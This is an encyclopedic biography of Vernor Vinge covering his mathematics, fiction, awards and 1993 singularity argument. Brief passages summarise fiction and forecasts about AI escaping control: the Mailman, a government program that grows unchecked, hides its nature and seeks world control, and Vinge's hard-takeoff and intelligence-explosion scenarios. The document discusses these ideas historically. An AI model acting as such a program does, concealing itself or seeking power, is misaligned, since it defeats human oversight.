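# Vernor Vinge: mathematician, science fiction writer and early forecaster of superhuman intelligence

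## Life and academic career, 1944–2024

Vernor Steffen Vinge (October 2, 1944 – March 20, 2024; surname pronounced VIN-jee) was an American mathematician, computer scientist and science fiction writer. He taught at San Diego State University for 28 years. He is best known for the technological singularity, his term for the point at which technology creates greater-than-human intelligence and earlier models of the future stop working. He first published the idea in a 1983 magazine column and argued for it at length in a 1993 paper. His novella *True Names* (1981) contained one of the earliest detailed depictions of what other writers soon called cyberspace.

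*In Memoriam* (2024), a tribute from the American science fiction writers' association SFWA, credits Vinge with five Hugo Awards. Members of the World Science Fiction Convention vote each year on the Hugo, science fiction's best-known prize. He also won the Prometheus Award, which the Libertarian Futurist Society gives for fiction about liberty, and the society chose two of his shorter works for its Hall of Fame, a separate honor for older works.

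Some readers were more interested in Vinge's forecasts than in his stories. An interviewer for Stanford Medicine did not care for Heinlein but sought Vinge out because his record of prediction was "pretty good". In the novel *Rainbows End* (2006), for instance, people see the world through eyewear that overlays it with data. People still argue over whether machines smarter than their makers would wipe out humanity, a debate that SFWA traces to Vinge's writing of 1983.

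### Michigan and the doctorate

Vinge was born in Waukesha, Wisconsin, and grew up in a family of geographers. His father, Clarence, taught geography at Michigan State University, and his mother, Ada Grace Rowlands Vinge, wrote two books with her husband, according to the New York Times obituary that Artdaily reprinted. The obituary says the family moved to East Lansing, where the university is located, but Vinge (1993), in *Bibliography for Vernor Vinge*, named neighboring Okemos. He read and wrote science fiction from childhood, but he told Katie Hafner, who profiled him for The New York Times in 2001, that he had dreamed of being a scientist and that "the science fiction was just part of the dreaming."

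He took a bachelor's degree in mathematics at Michigan State in 1966, then moved to the University of California, San Diego, for a master's (1968) and a doctorate (1971) under Stefan Warschawski. His doctorate was in fairly pure mathematics, though a tribute on the Hugo Book Club Blog calls it a computer science degree. His thesis, listed in the Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Vernor S. Vinge*, was "Solutions to Extremal Problems in E^p Spaces".

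An extremal problem asks for the largest or smallest value that a quantity can take under a constraint, and for the object that attains it. For example, of all rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the greatest area. In Vinge's problems the objects are analytic functions, which are functions of a complex number that have a derivative at every point of some region. The values of an analytic function on the boundary of the region determine all its values inside. Its value at one point can't be raised without changing it elsewhere, so the question of how large it can be has a definite and often surprising answer.

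A standard textbook example, not taken from Vinge's thesis, illustrates this kind of problem. It concerns functions on the unit disk, the set of complex numbers z with |z| < 1, written as power series, f(z) = a₀ + a₁z + a₂z² + … The size, or norm, of f is √(|a₀|² + |a₁|² + |a₂|² + …), and the functions with a finite norm make up the Hardy space H². The problem is to find how large |f(z₀)| can be at a fixed point z₀ in the disk if f has norm 1.

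The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds |f(z₀)| by the norm of f multiplied by √(1 + |z₀|² + |z₀|⁴ + …). The norm is 1 and the sum under the root is a geometric series, so the bound is 1/√(1 − |z₀|²). At z₀ = 0.6, the bound is 1/√0.64, or 1.25. The constant function f(z) = 1 equals only 1 there, and f(z) = z only 0.6. The function that reaches the bound is f(z) = 0.8/(1 − 0.6z), which has norm 1 and equals 0.8/0.64 = 1.25 at z₀.

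Vinge worked with more general regions and a harder question, and published the thesis results three years later. In *Solutions to Extremal Problems in Ep Space*, Vinge (1974) considered a bounded region whose edge consists of finitely many separate closed curves, so the region may have holes. A function F belongs to E^p if it is analytic in the region and the integral of |F|^p stays bounded along a sequence of curves closing in on the edge. (On the disk, with p = 2, this gives H² again.) Given a weight g and a function f on the edge, which need not be the edge values of any analytic function, the task is to find the F in E^p that minimizes the distance between f and gF.

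Two Soviet mathematicians, Tumarkin and Havinson, had already proved that there is exactly one best F when p is strictly between 1 and infinity. They had also proved that the smallest distance equals the largest value of a certain integral over functions in a companion space E^q, where q = p/(p − 1). The disk example is a problem of finding such a largest value, since Cauchy's integral formula expresses a function's value at a point inside the disk as an integral around the edge.

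To compute the best function, Vinge assumed that the edge curves turn smoothly enough and derived an equation that the leftover error f − gF must satisfy. For p = 2 the equation is linear and can be solved by repeatedly correcting a trial answer. Each round measures how far the trial answer is from satisfying the equation and adds a fraction c of the discrepancy. If c is small enough, each round multiplies the remaining error by at most 1 − c. With c = 0.3, where the problem permits a value that large, thirteen rounds reduce the error to less than a hundredth of its starting size. The older Rayleigh–Ritz method could also compute the answer for p = 2, but it guaranteed this steady reduction only for a much more restricted class of curves. When the weight g is also smooth, Vinge could rewrite the equation so that the approximations converge uniformly along the edge, not only on average.

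The thesis is largely about how to compute something, and the first page of the article names the US Air Force and NASA among the sponsors, but Vinge had barely touched a computer.

### Teaching at San Diego State

Vinge joined San Diego State University in 1972 as an assistant professor of mathematics and received tenure in 1977. According to the reference entry *Vinge, Vernor 1944- (Vernor Steffen Vinge)*, he became an associate professor in 1978 and held that rank until he retired.

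Vinge published mathematical research only briefly. The bibliography he compiled in 1993 lists three research papers, all from 1974: one on his thesis results, one with Warschawski and Frank Lesley on approximating functions by polynomials, and one with Arthur Sorkin, in the *Journal of the British Interplanetary Society*, on using Saturn's moon Titan as a gravitational brake. Its next nonfiction entries are a 1979 proposal in the computing magazine *Byte* about software piracy and a 1983 article on teaching the programming language FORTH.

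Vinge told Hafner that he did not start "playing with real computers" until the early 1970s, after arriving at San Diego State. His teaching gradually shifted to computer science, especially networks, operating systems and distributed systems, in which linked computers share a job. He said the courses constantly gave him ideas for stories. The university seems to have handled the shift informally. A 1995 paper still gives his address as the Department of Mathematical Sciences, while the university now lists him among its emeritus professors of computer science.

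That 1995 paper is the best surviving example of how Vinge worked as a scientist late in his career. He presented it that October in Cambridge, Massachusetts, at a conference for users of MATLAB, a program for numerical computing. By then, spacecraft had flown past two asteroids and found that one had a small moon. In *Asteroid Satellites and Tidal Moraines*, Vinge (1995) asked whether a near miss between two asteroids could produce such moons by pulling loose rock off the surface.

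The mechanism is the one behind ocean tides. A passing body pulls harder on rocks on the near side of an asteroid than it does on the asteroid as a whole, and if the difference exceeds the asteroid's own surface gravity, the rocks rise. Vinge chose units in which the distance between the two centers at closest approach is 1 and the combined mass is 1. An asteroid of mass m and radius r then loses rocks only if

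(1 − m) × (1/(1 − r)² − 1) > m/r².

The left side is the tidal pull at the nearest point and the right side is the asteroid's gravity. Vinge then used the computer to simulate the paths of individual rocks during encounters. Some went into orbit around their own asteroid, some around the passing body, and some escaped both. Others fell back in heaps, which Vinge named tidal moraines after the ridges of debris that glaciers leave.

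For an asteroid one kilometer in radius, the encounter that put rocks into orbit required an approach speed of about 90 meters per second, but asteroids in the main belt collide at an average of about 5,000. A pass close to Mars could produce moons at realistic speeds if an asteroid 37 kilometers in radius passed a little over 300 kilometers above the surface, but such events are rare, which makes them a weak basis for a theory of moons. Many of the moons would also have been short-lived. "Alas," Vinge wrote, the mechanism had both of the disadvantages of its rivals.

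The case for moraines was stronger. In one simulated pass at a plausible 4,780 meters per second, no rock flew farther than about 12 meters, but on rough ground even that would sweep debris out from behind some obstacles and pile it against others. He suggested that such patterns, if spacecraft ever found them, might help work out the history of the asteroids. The paper is modest work, and he is frank about that, calling parts of his own code "inelegant" and arguing against the result he had hoped for.

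Vinge retired in August 2000 to write full time. John Carroll, a computer science colleague who later became the executor of his estate, told the New York Times that Vinge liked teaching and the students liked him, but he could find time to write only between semesters, mostly in the summers. "Something had to give," Carroll wrote, and other people could teach the courses but not write the novels.

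### Fiction before 1981

Vinge wrote "Bookworm, Run!" in 1962, as a high school senior, well before he began the academic career that left him less time for fiction. In the story, experimenters link a chimpanzee's brain to a computer's store of information, and the chimpanzee escapes. Vinge said decades later that he had simply extrapolated from existing technology and found himself "precipitated over an abyss", because a writer who imagines a mind greater than a human's has to say what it thinks. Starting with a chimpanzee presumably made the problem more manageable.

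The story did not appear in *Analog* until March 1966, so Vinge's first publication was "Apartness", which he sold in 1964 and which came out in the British magazine *New Worlds* in June 1965. It is set in the southern hemisphere, where the survivors of a nuclear war are slowly recovering lost technology. He published about a dozen more stories over the next ten years, most of them in *Analog*. In "The Accomplice" (1967), someone steals time on a mainframe computer to make an animated film of *The Lord of the Rings*. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Vinge, Vernor* singles this out as a remarkable prediction.

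Vinge was still a graduate student when his first novel, *Grimm's World* (1969), grew out of a story from the year before. It follows the staff of a 700-year-old science fiction magazine, who publish it from a gigantic barge that sails around a primitive planet. The magazine is the source of the planet's technical progress. The heroine, Tatja Grimm, is a misfit because she is far more intelligent than anyone around her. Like the chimpanzee, she is an early protagonist whose mind has outgrown her surroundings, created years before Vinge had a theory about it. *The Witling* (1976) is set on a colony planet where human intruders meet natives who can teleport. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction describes both novels as chilly, with a sense that individual lives are bleak and often brutish.

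None of this made Vinge famous. In 1972 he had married Joan Dennison, who became a successful science fiction writer as Joan D. Vinge. They wrote one story together, "The Peddler's Apprentice" (1975), and divorced in 1979. After *The Witling*, he published no fiction for about five years while he worked mainly in computer science. His next work of fiction, *True Names*, appeared in February 1981.

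### Last years

Vinge did not publish novels any faster after he retired. He had published four between 1984 and 1999 while working full-time. In the eleven years after leaving his job he published two, *Rainbows End* and *The Children of the Sky* (2011), along with two prize-winning novellas. *Rainbows End* took about five years, partly because real events kept making the plot out of date. He also spoke often in public. The list of talks on his university web page, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, includes a 2012 lecture on group minds at Singularity University, a Silicon Valley institution named after his idea, and a 2013 visit to a computing club at San Diego State. From 1999 on, he helped choose the winner of the Free Software Foundation's annual award in most years.

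Accounts differ on whether Vinge went on writing after 2011. Black Gate's *Vernor Vinge, October 2, 1944 — March 20, 2024* says that he had retired from it, and The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction likewise says he stopped, apart from two very short stories in the journal *Nature* in 2015 and 2017. Other obituaries said he was working on a sequel to *Rainbows End*. He had meant to write one. In Locus' *Vernor Vinge* (2008), an interview, he said the book "cries out for a sequel" and wondered whether waiting ten years might improve it. No sequel has appeared, but both accounts could be true, since he was ill for several years and had an unfinished book in mind.

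Vinge died of Parkinson's disease on March 20, 2024, in an assisted living facility in the La Jolla area of San Diego. He was 79.

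## Fiction and awards, from True Names to Rainbows End

### *True Names* (1981)

*True Names*, the novella that made Vinge's reputation, grew out of a chat with a stranger. In Kelly's *Singular Visionary* (1995), an interview for *Wired*, Vinge dated the chat to 1978 or 1979, when San Diego State had acquired a small computer with a few telephone lines for remote users. To work from home, he had bought a terminal and a 300-baud modem, which carried about 30 characters a second. One day another user contacted him through TALK, a program that let two people on the same machine type to each other. In a later account, which the historian Janet Abbate quotes in *True Risks?*, Vinge said that both gave false names and tried to work out who the other was. Vinge ended the chat by claiming that he was a personality simulator and that his artificial nature would show if he kept talking. He then realized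 that he had just lived a science fiction story.

In the novella *True Names*, hackers connect their brains to a worldwide network and experience it as a landscape called the Other Plane. Stepping stones across a swamp represent the route between computer systems. Programs are spells, and the hackers call themselves warlocks. They hide their legal names even from each other, because anyone who learns a warlock's "true name" can find and threaten the person behind it. Federal agents discover that the warlock Mr. Slippery is the novelist Roger Pollack, and they force him to hunt for the Mailman, a newcomer who seems to want control of the world.

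The Mailman answers only in writing and after long delays, which leads Mr. Slippery and his ally Erythrina to suspect an alien far from Earth. It is actually software that the National Security Agency built to protect government systems. Someone left it running by mistake, and it slowly grew. It needs much longer than a person to compose a reply that passes for human, so it avoids live conversation. Vinge had once jokingly posed as a program that would give itself away by talking, and with the Mailman he reversed the joke by having such a program pose as a human. The character also illustrates the difference between how well a mind thinks and how fast it thinks.

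The two warlocks win by taking over so much of the world's computing power that they briefly become far more than human. The story describes Mr. Slippery's ordinary self as "an insect wandering in the cathedral his mind had become". They then give up the power, but Erythrina, who in the real world is an old woman losing her memory, has begun copying her personality into the Mailman's code.

*True Names* came out three years before William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984), though Gibson coined the word "cyberspace" in a 1982 short story. Daniel Galouye's *Simulacron-3* had put a whole simulated city inside a computer in 1964, although *Vinge's Singular Vision* (2006), Stewart Brand's review of a later Vinge novel in MIT Technology Review, called *True Names* the earliest immersive virtual world in fiction. Abbate's narrower comparison holds up better. The only earlier work she considers comparable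 is John Brunner's *The Shockwave Rider* (1975), whose hacker changes records through the network but never meets anyone inside it. Vinge has a strong claim to the first detailed picture of a network as a place where people gather under invented identities.

Programmers took the story seriously. Chip Morningstar and Randall Farmer, who designed Habitat, an early online world for Lucasfilm Games, named it as an inspiration and put Vinge's face on the game's currency. Timothy May, a former Intel physicist, used the phrase "true name" in his "Crypto Anarchist Manifesto" of 1988, and members of the Cypherpunks, a mailing list for people who wanted strong encryption to be available to private individuals, urged newcomers to read the novella. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, wrote an afterword for it in 1983. He predicted that people would one day state what they wanted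 and leave intelligent programs to write the code. He thought the ultimate risk would come from programs designed to make themselves ever more powerful, as the Mailman had. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction is less enthusiastic about the story, finding the plot tangled in places but the vision of cyberspace prescient.

### *The Peace War* (1984) and *Marooned in Realtime* (1986)

Vinge built his next two novels around the bobble, a mirrored sphere inside which time stops. Whatever a bobble encloses comes out unchanged years later.

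In *The Peace War*, scientists at a weapons laboratory invent the device, end war by enclosing the world's armies, and then rule as the Peace Authority, which bans any technology that might threaten it. They believe bobbles last forever and the people inside have suffocated. Half a century later the first bobbles burst, and the people who step out think it is still the day they were captured. The rebels' best weapon is a boy who can link his mind directly to a computer. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction praises Vinge's grasp of computing and genetic engineering but complains that yet another hero with seemingly paranormal gifts makes the book feel less new. The novel was a Hugo finalist, according to the Science Fiction Awards Database's *Vernor Vinge Chronology*.

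*Marooned in Realtime* uses the bobble as a one-way time machine. About three hundred people were in stasis when everyone else disappeared in the 23rd century. They regroup some fifty million years later, hoping to restart the human race. The book is also a murder mystery. Someone sabotages the group's equipment so that one of its leaders is left outside when the others skip ahead, and she lives out her last forty years alone on Earth.

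None of the survivors can say what happened to humanity. Some suspect an alien attack and others a war. Those who entered stasis last remember people and computers joining ever more closely, and technology advancing so fast that travelers who left a few years later had far more powerful machines. They suspect that humanity turned into something else and left. Because all the characters missed the technological singularity, Vinge could write a novel about it without describing it. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction compares his empty Earth to an abandoned playground and praises the plot, but notes his "usual coldness". The novel was a Hugo finalist and won the Prometheus Award.

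### *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992)

By this time Vinge's beliefs about the future were making it hard to write the stories he liked best. He loved both rigorous science fiction and stories on the scale of interstellar empires. But if minds greater than ours were coming soon, such empires would belong to them, and he could not write convincingly about their lives for human readers. In a 2003 interview for the magazine *Strange Horizons*, he told Jayme Lynn Blaschke that he knew two ways around the problem. He could imagine a disaster large enough to set technology back, or he could use the Zones of Thought, which he called "a very tunable restriction on progress".

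The laws of physics in this fictional galaxy change with distance from the center, and so do the minds they allow. Intelligence can't exist at all in the Unthinking Depths, at the core. The Slow Zone surrounds the Depths and contains Earth. Nothing there travels faster than light, and machines never become truly intelligent. Farther out, in the Beyond, ships outrun light and automation can surpass human ability, increasingly so with distance from the core. The Transcend, past the Beyond, is home to godlike minds called Powers. When a ship travels inward, its computers become stupid and its engines stop working.

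The arrangement replaces a sequence in time with one in space, so Vinge could put superhuman minds at the edge of the galaxy and set his characters' adventures nearer the middle, where the problems are still of human size. The Slow Zone also offers a playful answer to Fermi's paradox, the question of why astronomers see no sign of other civilizations. In his fiction, the advanced ones live where Earth's physics doesn't apply. Vinge did not believe in the Zones, which he called "just a fiction to make these stories possible" in McCauley's *Vernor Vinge Norwescon 33 Interview* (2009).

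The plot begins when human researchers at the edge of the Transcend open an archive and wake the Blight, a Power that has slept for five billion years. It spreads through the Beyond, absorbing civilizations and controlling their people. One family escapes with something that may stop the Blight and lands on a planet near the Slow Zone, where the natives, the Tines, have medieval technology.

A single Tine resembles a dog and is not much more intelligent. Several form a pack, which is one person with a name, a memory and a character. Vinge explained in Publishers Weekly's *After Singularity, Chop Wood, Carry Water* (2011) that the members share their thoughts as sound, up to many octaves above human hearing. A pack therefore has to stay close to think, and two packs that come too near each other begin to lose their separate minds. When a member dies, the pack may take in a new one, and the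 person changes. A tyrant breeds and combines members to produce the personalities he wants.

Philosophers have long asked whether a person who replaced every part would still be the same person, and the Tines face this question in family life. Vinge also found the Tines hard to write about because stock phrases, such as "I'm a little bit hungry," took on literal meanings, as he told Locus.

The humans stop the Blight by pushing the Slow Zone outward over part of the Beyond. This strands or destroys a great many civilizations that had nothing to do with the war, which may be why The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction calls the book "bracingly chill in its ultimate implications". The entry is otherwise admiring, with some amusement at the galactic information network, whose messages look much like those in online discussion groups of about 1990. Vinge later defended the network in Ottinger's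 *A Chat with Vernor Vinge* (2011), pointing out that nobody could fairly complain about low data rates on an interstellar, faster-than-light network.

*A Fire Upon the Deep* tied with Connie Willis's *Doomsday Book* for the 1993 Hugo, ahead of Kim Stanley Robinson's *Red Mars* (Hugo Awards, *1993 Hugo Awards*). In *A Book to Make You Fall in Love with Science Fiction*, Brown (2017) wrote that Vinge's novel "completely knocks you off your feet".

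Vinge published the direct sequel, *The Children of the Sky*, 19 years after the first book. It takes place on the Tines' world about ten years after that book ends. The stranded humans, raised among machines that did everything for them, have to rebuild technology by hand before what remains of the Blight's fleet, travelling slower than light, reaches them. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction found it more intimate than the earlier books and inconclusive.

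### *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999)

The prequel takes place about 30,000 years before *A Fire Upon the Deep* and entirely in the Slow Zone, although no one in it knows that the Zones exist. Humans have spread to many planets in slower-than-light ships. In thousands of years they have not managed to build a thinking machine, and they count artificial intelligence among the failed dreams of an earlier age. Civilizations rise, become too complicated to manage, and collapse. *A Finite Future* (2011), a retrospective at Tor.com, notes that large space operas rarely assume that technical progress has a limit.

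*A Deepness in the Sky* is about what people would do if they needed machine intelligence and could not have it. The Emergents, one of two human fleets that reach a planet of spiderlike aliens, use a substitute they call Focus. They infect a person with a virus that lives in the brain and adjust it until the victim cares about nothing except one specialty. Focused people translate languages, write software and watch everyone else, and the Emergents link them into a system that does the work of an intelligent computer. The victims love their work and don't ask for freedom. Pham Nuwen, a founder of the rival Qeng Ho traders, wants to use Focus to hold a lasting civilization together, and much of the suspense depends on whether he will.

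Vinge hid part of this argument in how he told the story. The chapters about the aliens are cozy, with spiders who drive cars and worry about their children. Readers eventually learn that these chapters are the work of Focused translators, who made the spiders seem human. At the end, the surviving spacefarers look for the source of the planet's marvels in the wrong direction, heading toward the galactic core and away from the Beyond, where all their failed dreams would have been possible.

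The Hugo vote was close. Voters rank the finalists, and each round of counting eliminates the last-placed book and passes its ballots to the voters' next choices. According to figures from Chicon 2000, that year's World Science Fiction Convention, Vinge started with 246 first choices to 237 for Lois McMaster Bujold's *A Civil Campaign*. By the fourth round he led by 312 to 308. When Neal Stephenson's *Cryptonomicon* was eliminated, 121 of its votes went to Vinge and 48 to Bujold, and he won by 433 to 356.

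### Two novellas

Vinge won his next two Hugos for shorter work. In "Fast Times at Fairmont High" (2001), schoolchildren in a near-future San Diego wear their computers, live online, and dread the exam that limits their access to outside help. Vinge used the setting again in *Rainbows End*.

"The Cookie Monster" (2003) begins as a comedy about a woman's first day in customer support. She receives an insulting email containing details of her childhood that no stranger could know. When she investigates, she and her colleagues learn that they are simulations, copied from real people and restarted repeatedly so that their owner always has fresh, motivated workers. They cannot remember earlier runs, so they must smuggle notes to their later selves. The title is a pun on cookies, the small files that websites use to remember visitors. The owner needs only ordinary human minds that run fast and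 never get tired of the job.

### *Rainbows End* (2006) and the real 2025

In *Rainbows End*, Robert Gu, a famous poet and an unpleasant man, has lost years to Alzheimer's disease. Doctors cure him, and he goes back to school in the San Diego of 2025 to learn how to live there. He joins a group of elderly academics who want to stop the destruction of a university library, and their plot gets entangled in an intelligence official's secret work on mind control. A mysterious fixer who appears as a cartoon rabbit manipulates everyone. Vinge never settles whether Rabbit is an artificial intelligence.

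*Rainbows End* won the 2007 Hugo over nominees including Peter Watts's *Blindsight* and Charles Stross's *Glasshouse*, according to the Hugo Awards' *2007 Hugo Awards*. Reviewers were more divided. Publishers Weekly, in a review on Apple Books' *Rainbows End* page, found the technology dazzling and the drama weak. A review in Strange Horizons focused more on Vinge's worry that creativity would wither once anyone could make a film without years of study.

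Vinge gave *Rainbows End* a specific date, so readers can check its predictions. Its library scene looked like satire in 2006. Campus Technology's *We Had to Destroy the Library in Order To Save It* (2007) quotes the passage, in which a company feeds the books into a shredder and the scraps fly down a fabric tunnel lined with thousands of tiny cameras. Software then reassembles the text. Vinge told Locus that no real librarian was proposing this, but he saw a legal advantage in it: "afterwards you still have only one copy!"

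In June 2025 William Alsup, a federal judge in California, ruled on something similar. Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, had bought millions of print books, and its contractors had cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and thrown the paper away. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025) held that this was lawful, partly because it added no copies. "The print original was destroyed. One replaced the other", Alsup wrote, in a passage quoted in Goodwin's *District Court Issues AI Fair Use Decision* (2025). His argument resembles Vinge's joke, although Anthropic bought its books on the open market, many of them used, and did not empty a university's shelves. Alsup also refused to excuse the more than seven million pirated copies that the company had downloaded earlier.

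Vinge predicted wearable displays too early. His characters wear computers sewn into their clothes and contact lenses that overlay images on their surroundings, and nobody needs a telephone or a television. In 2009 he told McCauley that he hoped head-up displays would soon be ordinary consumer goods. Mojo Vision built a prototype contact lens with a display but stopped developing it in 2023. In the real 2025 people still carried smartphones, though Meta began selling glasses with a small screen in one lens that September.

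Medicine was further behind. Gu recovers his mind almost completely, but the best that doctors could offer in 2025 were antibody drugs such as lecanemab, which slowed decline by about a quarter over 18 months in its main trial and did not restore lost abilities.

The novel differs most from the real 2025 in who does the thinking. Its schools teach "search and analysis" as the core skill of the economy, and swarms of human analysts sift intelligence for the government. By the real 2025, hundreds of millions of people were asking chatbots to search and analyze for them, and Anthropic had scanned its books partly to train one. In the novel, only Rabbit might be a conversational machine, and the other characters treat it as a mystery.

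### The award record and the libertarian judges

The Hugo Awards' lists, the Chicon count and the Libertarian Futurist Society's *Prometheus Awards* give the following record.

| Year | Honor | Work |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | Prometheus Award, Best Novel | *Marooned in Realtime* |
| 1993 | Hugo, Best Novel | *A Fire Upon the Deep* (tied with Connie Willis's *Doomsday Book*) |
| 2000 | Hugo, Best Novel | *A Deepness in the Sky* |
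| 2000 | Prometheus Award, Best Novel | *A Deepness in the Sky* |
| 2002 | Hugo, Best Novella | "Fast Times at Fairmont High" |
| 2004 | Hugo, Best Novella | "The Cookie Monster" |
| 2004 | Prometheus Hall of Fame | "The Ungoverned" |
| 2007 | Hugo, Best Novel | *Rainbows End* |
| 2007 | Prometheus Hall of Fame | *True Names* (tied with Sinclair Lewis's *It Can't Happen Here*) |
| 2014 | Special Prometheus Award | Lifetime achievement |

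Other pages give different years. Locus dates the novellas by publication, 2001 and 2003, but the Hugo Awards' *2002 Hugo Awards* and *2004 Hugo Awards* use the years of the ceremonies. An obituary notice on the libertarians' blog, published alongside Grossberg's *The late great Vernor Vinge* (2024), dates *True Names*' induction into the Hall of Fame to 2004, the year "The Ungoverned" was inducted.

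When the Libertarian Futurist Society (2007) honored *True Names*, it explained that the Prometheus judges look for fiction about free futures, human rights and the conflict between individuals and coercive governments. The judges valued the novella for showing how a struggle for control might enter a new medium. Grossberg and Chris Hibbert added that the hackers act from curiosity or a desire for profit, and that both are respectable motives. *True Names* beat finalists including *Animal Farm* and *The Lord of the Rings*.

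"The Ungoverned" (1985), a sequel to *The Peace War*, is the closest Vinge's fiction comes to a political program. The state of New Mexico invades Kansas, which has no government, and meets residents who buy protection from private companies or arm themselves. Grossberg considers it one of the few stories that make a fully libertarian society plausible. He and William Stoddard read *A Deepness in the Sky* as a warning about centralized power and a case for free trade among distant worlds. The novel supports that reading, since the slavers run a police state and their opponents are merchants. But Vinge also has societies collapse through subtle failures in their computing systems, which can happen no matter who governs.

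The Prometheus Award judges did not always choose Vinge's novels. In 2007 they gave the award for Best Novel to *Glasshouse*, at the same convention in Yokohama where *Rainbows End* beat it for the Hugo.

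## The argument that superhuman intelligence would end the human era

### From a conference panel to a NASA symposium

Vinge had touched on the problem of superhuman minds since "Bookworm, Run!", but he had no name for it until 1982, when he spoke on a panel at the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) meeting in Pittsburgh. He argued that things would become very different soon after anyone built a machine as intelligent as a human. New ideas would no longer come from people, so people could not predict them. In a 2001 interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity*, he said he first used the term "technological singularity" on that panel.

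At the conference he met the roboticist Hans Moravec, who agreed with everything except the word "singularity". Vinge recounted their conversation in a 2008 interview, which Orban (2024) published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* after Vinge's death. Moravec expected the change to seem smooth to anyone taking part in it, and said, "I intend to ride that curve". By the time of the interview, Vinge allowed that his own claim might be moot if people became smarter along the way.

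Vinge first published the argument in the January 1983 issue of the magazine *Omni*, in a column of about 900 words that he later called a "fling at the Singularity". He wrote that humans would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". Physicists call that center a singularity because their equations stop giving sensible answers there. Vinge already felt the difficulty that later led him to invent the Zones of Thought, and wrote that any story set more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between.

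He made the full argument ten years later, at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute sponsored on March 30 and 31, 1993. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) forecast in its abstract that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, and continued: "Shortly after, the human era will be ended." He did not necessarily mean extinction. He usually compared the change to the rise of humans among the animals, most of which survived but no longer had much influence on what happened to the planet.

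### What Vinge took from von Neumann and Good

Vinge found a precedent for his term in a memoir of John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician who helped design early computers. Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, recalled a conversation about accelerating technology, which seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", a point after which life could not go on in its familiar form. Vinge wrote that von Neumann "even uses the term singularity", but Ulam only summarized the conversation, without dating it or saying which of them chose the word.

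"Essential singularity" is a technical term from the branch of mathematics in which Vinge wrote his thesis. A mathematician who knows an analytic function in one region can often extend it step by step into others, a procedure called analytic continuation. Near an essential singularity, a function varies wildly. For example, e^(1/z) has one at z = 0 and takes every value except zero within any circle around that point, however small. On the next page of the memoir, Ulam wrote that von Neumann's knowledge of history shaped his forecasts through "a sort of analytic continuation". If Ulam meant to connect the two phrases, a singularity in history is where that kind of forecasting fails, which is close to what Vinge meant.

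Vinge thought von Neumann had in mind ordinary progress, only faster. For Vinge, the essential element was technology's creation of something smarter than a human. Without that, he expected "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

Vinge took the mechanism from I. J. Good, a British statistician. In 1965 Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century.

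Vinge complained that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences. A machine like that would not be humanity's tool, he wrote, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. His complaint is fair to the passage he quoted but unfair to Good, who had already written in a 1959 lecture at IBM, quoted by Stafforini, that the explosion might lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem.

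### Four routes and two forecasts

Good had written only about machines. Vinge listed four ways in which technology might produce superhuman intelligence:

- Researchers might build computers that are "awake" and more intelligent than people.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a single intelligence.
- The connection between people and computers might become so close that the users count as superhuman.
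- Biologists might improve the human brain itself.

In notes for a later talk, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005), he also listed swarms of tiny linked processors as a separate possibility.

Vinge treated the number of routes as a reason for confidence. If four routes were independent and each had a 30% chance of success, the chance of at least one succeeding would be 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%. But Vinge's routes were not independent. He wrote that the first three depended largely on better computer hardware, and in a comment added to a reprint, *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013), he said that the biological route did too, indirectly. If hardware stopped improving, all four might fail together.

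The paper forecasts that greater-than-human intelligence would be created within thirty years, which means by 2023. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to Vinge that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. To avoid a deadline that could keep moving, Vinge added that he would be surprised if the event occurred "before 2005 or after 2030". This second forecast is more useful because it allows for error in both directions.

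### Why progress would speed itself up

Vinge based this step on an analogy with evolution. Animals adapt, but often no faster than natural selection allows, because it can test a new design only by whether the animals that have it live or die. Humans can imagine the results of an action before trying it, so they can solve many problems thousands of times faster. A greater intelligence could do this faster still, and could use the time saved to create a more intelligent successor.

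The argument requires machines' design ability to grow faster than the difficulty of designing their successors. Suppose the first superhuman machine takes two years to design its successor, and each generation works twice as fast as the one before. The design times are then 2, 1, ½, ¼ … years, and their total never exceeds four years, however many generations there are. If each new design is also twice as hard as the last, every generation takes two years and there is no runaway. Vinge wrote that there "seems no reason" why progress would not include the creation of still more intelligent minds on a shorter time scale, but his paper has no equations and does not show that ability would grow faster than difficulty.

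He expected the transition to be faster than any earlier technical revolution, and possibly a surprise to the researchers who caused it. He imagined them protesting that they had only been "tweaking some parameters". In 2008 he told Orban that he could imagine a hard takeoff of about a hundred hours, although most of his friends found this unbelievable. His evidence was the Slammer worm, a malicious program that he remembered spreading to nearly every computer it could reach in about 20 minutes. The worm shows how fast a finished program can copy itself across a network, but it is much weaker evidence of how fast a mind could improve its own design.

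There would be signs that the event was approaching. Automation would take over increasingly high-level work, and a shrinking elite would hold the truly productive jobs, until the old predictions of technological unemployment came true. Ideas would also spread faster. When Vinge began writing, a radical idea took decades to become familiar, but by 1993 it seemed to take about eighteen months, though he conceded that he might just be losing his imagination as he got older.

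### How much depends on the hardware estimate

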